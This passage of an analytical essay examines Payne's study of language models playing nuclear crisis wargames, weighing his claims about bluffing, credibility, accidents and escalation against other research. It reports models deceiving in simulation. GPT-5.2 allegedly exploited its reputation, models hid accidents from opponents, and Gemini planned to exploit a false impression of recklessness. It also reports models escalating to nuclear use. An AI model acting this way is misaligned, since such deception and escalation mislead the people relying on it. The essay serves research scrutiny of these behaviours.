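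The difference matters for judging GPT-5.2's honesty. Payne says that on this turn GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for not following through. But if the accident account is right, GPT-5.2 did exactly what it announced. Gemini was surprised because GPT-5.2 had over-signalled on the previous turn and then stopped.

In a game over mining rights, Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had announced a major conventional operation on each of five turns and had followed through every time. Claude predicted another, but GPT-5.2 used a nuclear weapon on the last turn and won.

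Both surprises have a simpler explanation than a long deception. GPT-5.2 was losing, and in the mining game it wrote that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat". On the last turn, a leader no longer has to fear the opponent's next move, as it does earlier in the game, and under these rules a more aggressive move wins territory. An opponent who considered what GPT-5.2 stood to gain could have predicted the escalation without deciding whether it was honest.

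Gemini came close to this in another deadline game. It wrote that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but forecast only a nuclear threat. Payne sees this as a failure to turn a correct warning into a correct forecast. The format may partly explain it. Each model had to name a single option, so one that put the chance of a strike at 30% would have had to name something milder. The purchasing agent avoids this problem because it works with probabilities.

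Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because the open-ended games used different scenarios. Some of the deadline scenarios came close to recommending nuclear weapons. In one, success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, "all options must be considered" when the alternative is national annihilation.

Still, a deadline is a good reason to give the record less weight. If the sales manager will lose her job on Friday unless she gets a higher price, her five empty threats in earlier years are weak evidence of what she will do this time.

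### Threats that seldom worked

The models made 268 nuclear-level moves, from announcements (scored 125) upwards, after which the opponent had another turn. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of them. After moves scored 450 or more, opponents de-escalated 18% of the time according to Payne's text, but 14% (four times in 28) according to his table. His summary applies the 25% figure to the use of tactical nuclear weapons, and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported it similarly.

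Whichever figure is right, it is hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated after ordinary moves. If that rate was only 10%, nuclear moves made de-escalation more likely, but if it was 40%, they made it less likely.

The figures are also not evidence that opponents took the threats for bluffs. In the biscuit dispute, yielding is better for the agent than losing the deliveries, so it should yield to a threat it believes. In Payne's game, a model that backed down lost territory, and a nuclear attack lowered its score only through lost territory and weakened forces. A model could therefore believe a threat completely and still do better by standing firm. The same scoring may explain why no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, a result Payne found puzzling and somewhat alarming.

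Payne also counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". Opponents de-escalated after 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to act on them, while Claude made 34 and followed through more consistently. Yet opponents de-escalated about equally often, after 27% of GPT-5.2's threats and 29% of Claude's. The opponents wrote at length about credibility, but these figures don't suggest that credibility had much influence on whether they de-escalated.

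Payne goes further in the abstract, claiming that high mutual credibility accelerated conflict. The main evidence is one game in which two copies of Claude that rated each other highly credible reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other just as credible, but in 40 turns neither went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. With one game of each, the difference could come from the models, the scenarios or chance.

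#### Accidents that looked like intentions

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The simulation notified the affected model and prompted it to consider telling its opponent, but none did. Some treated the misunderstanding as useful. After one accident, Gemini wrote that its opponent now probably saw it as more reckless than it was, and that it would use this impression to secure its gains.

Admitting the accident might not have helped much, because a side that had acted deliberately could have claimed the same thing. Giving back the territory gained would have been more convincing.

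Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this with the human habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character. If accidents account for up to 46 of the 105 actions that exceeded their signals, a well-calibrated opponent should often have suspected an accident.

GPT-5.2 did raise a similar possibility, writing that Claude either misjudged how others would see its moves or couldn't control its own escalation. Payne calls this pure projection, because he thinks Claude exceeded its signals on purpose. But the game included random accidents, so a lack of control was sometimes the correct explanation.

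### How much of the reasoning came from the prompts

Payne writes that the models attempted deception spontaneously and assessed their opponents unprompted, which is hard to reconcile with his procedure. On every turn, the prompts required each model to consider what another mind believed before moving. It had to assess how credible its opponent was, how well the opponent predicted it, and how well the opponent judged its credibility. Asking separately for a public signal and a private action also suggested to the models that the two might differ.

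The prompts also gave the leaders personalities. They described Beta's leader as "unpredictable", "cunning" and "dramatic", with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado". When Gemini played this leader, it wrote that its "intuitive with bravado" style and unpredictable behaviour were tools it used intentionally. Payne says this echoes Schelling's rationality of irrationality, but much of Gemini's wording came from its instructions.

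The same applies to some of the models' insights into each other. GPT-5.2 said Gemini was prone to erratic, dramatic gestures and had a "dangerously high risk tolerance", and Payne includes this among assessments that "emerged organically". But Alpha's intelligence briefing had already called Beta's leader erratic, prone to dramatic gestures and "dangerously high" in risk tolerance.

Payne anticipated part of this objection. Each model played both leaders, and he reports that its style stayed recognisable in either role. Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of its turns, Claude on 14% and GPT-5.2 on none, although all three sometimes had the same script. These results are reasonable evidence that the models differ, though Payne doesn't give separate figures for each role. They don't show that the models would have thought about an opponent's beliefs without being asked.

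Payne asked the models for forecasts in every game, so he can't compare how they play with and without forecasting. That comparison matters because, in the inspection game that Sohail and colleagues used, models earned more when asked to predict the opponent first. A purchasing agent that is only told to answer an email may reason much less about the sender than Payne's models did about their opponents.

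### Where the escalation came from

In 95% of the games, at least one side made a move scored at 450 or more, and in 76% at least one side went as far as threatening cities. Researchers disagree about whether the models, their training data or the game caused this.

Payne attributes much of the difference between models to training. He suspects that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people approve of, made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until a deadline made defeat look certain. He can't test this because OpenAI doesn't publish enough about how it trained the model.

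Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, focus instead on the texts that models learn from. The classic writings on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing it. They discuss their doubts in private, so models can't learn from those discussions.

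If so, the training data contain a lot of over-signalling and few of the discussions that would reveal it. A model might then take real governments' threats too literally, or escalate because it has learned that leaders do. Panda and Reddie consider this explanation plausible but admit that nobody knows how models weigh such material.

The rules of the game are the suspect in a small experiment by League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. The two analysts work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which helps design American nuclear weapons. They had AI players lead two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, through a border crisis in three versions:

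- With no set goals, the players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.
- When Red also received new tactical nuclear weapons, they avoided war again, this time without demonstrations.
- When Red received an explicit goal, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't name the models. Their game also differed from Payne's because players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They say they can't tell which difference mattered. But their third version suggests that escalation doesn't require a menu, because its players wrote their own moves and still used nuclear weapons.

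Payne's prompts set goals much like Red's. In the mining scenario, for example, the side with more territory on turn 15 would win everything. In a Hacker News discussion of his summary, a commenter in nick238's thread, *Shall we play a game?*, repeated a complaint that, in the released code, the prompt for the deadline games told models that nuclear options "could be important strategic tools". If the quotation is accurate, the instructions themselves made nuclear use seem more acceptable.

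Still, the rules can't explain everything. In the scenario about holding an alliance together, a game between Claude and Gemini reached 850, while the one between two copies of GPT-5.2 never passed 125. The instructions were the same, so the models must account for some of the difference, though one game per pairing is weak evidence of how much.

League and Dawson propose an experiment that would help. It would use one fixed version of a model and one scenario, and vary whether the players choose from a menu and whether the game gives them a goal. They estimate it would take a few hundred runs. Of the studies described here, their own trial comes closest to rerunning Payne's, but it doesn't repeat his design with newer models. Payne wrote in February that some follow-up work was under way, and the developers of all three models have since released newer ones.

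### Comparing the models with people

No person played Payne's scenarios, although the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons more often and earlier than humans "in the same scenarios". Payne compares the models with history, in which no government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. But leaders' decisions could have killed real people, and leaders did not automatically gain territory by escalating, as the models did in the game. People might also use nuclear weapons freely in a game that rewards it.

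*Human vs. Machine* (2024), an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, did compare models with people. It gave national security experts and language models the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. As Payne summarises it, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were strongly affected by how the scenario was presented. They also failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents. An agent with that weakness would treat a habitual bluffer and an honest sender alike.

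Both those models and the ones that Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested in 2024 are now several generations old. Rivera's team found that several of the models they tested tended to escalate. In each of their simulations, a single model, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2, ran all eight nations, according to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Payne's models described their opponents differently, which looks like progress, although his briefings and the record of past moves gave them much of the material for those descriptions.

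Some researchers doubt that better models would solve the problem. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that a language model can't stand in for a human player. People arrive with grudges and favourites, forget things unevenly, and play with survival in mind, whereas a model looks for the best way to reach its goal. Payne tried to imitate forgetting with his memory rule, but he decided what the models would forget and how fast, while a real leader might forget last week's threat and remember an insult from ten years ago.

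Panda and Reddie also say that games between models produce data about models, not people. League and Dawson accept this but think the models are worth studying in their own right, because AI systems may come to advise leaders and perhaps make some decisions themselves. They want researchers to run comparable games with people and with models to find out where their decisions differ.

Testing how well people and models read each other's bluffs would also require them to play each other. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points about two thirds of the time, but its opponents never tired, held no grudges from earlier games and explained themselves in writing on every turn. Payne's results don't show how accurate Claude would be against a frightened president, or whether the president would believe its warnings.
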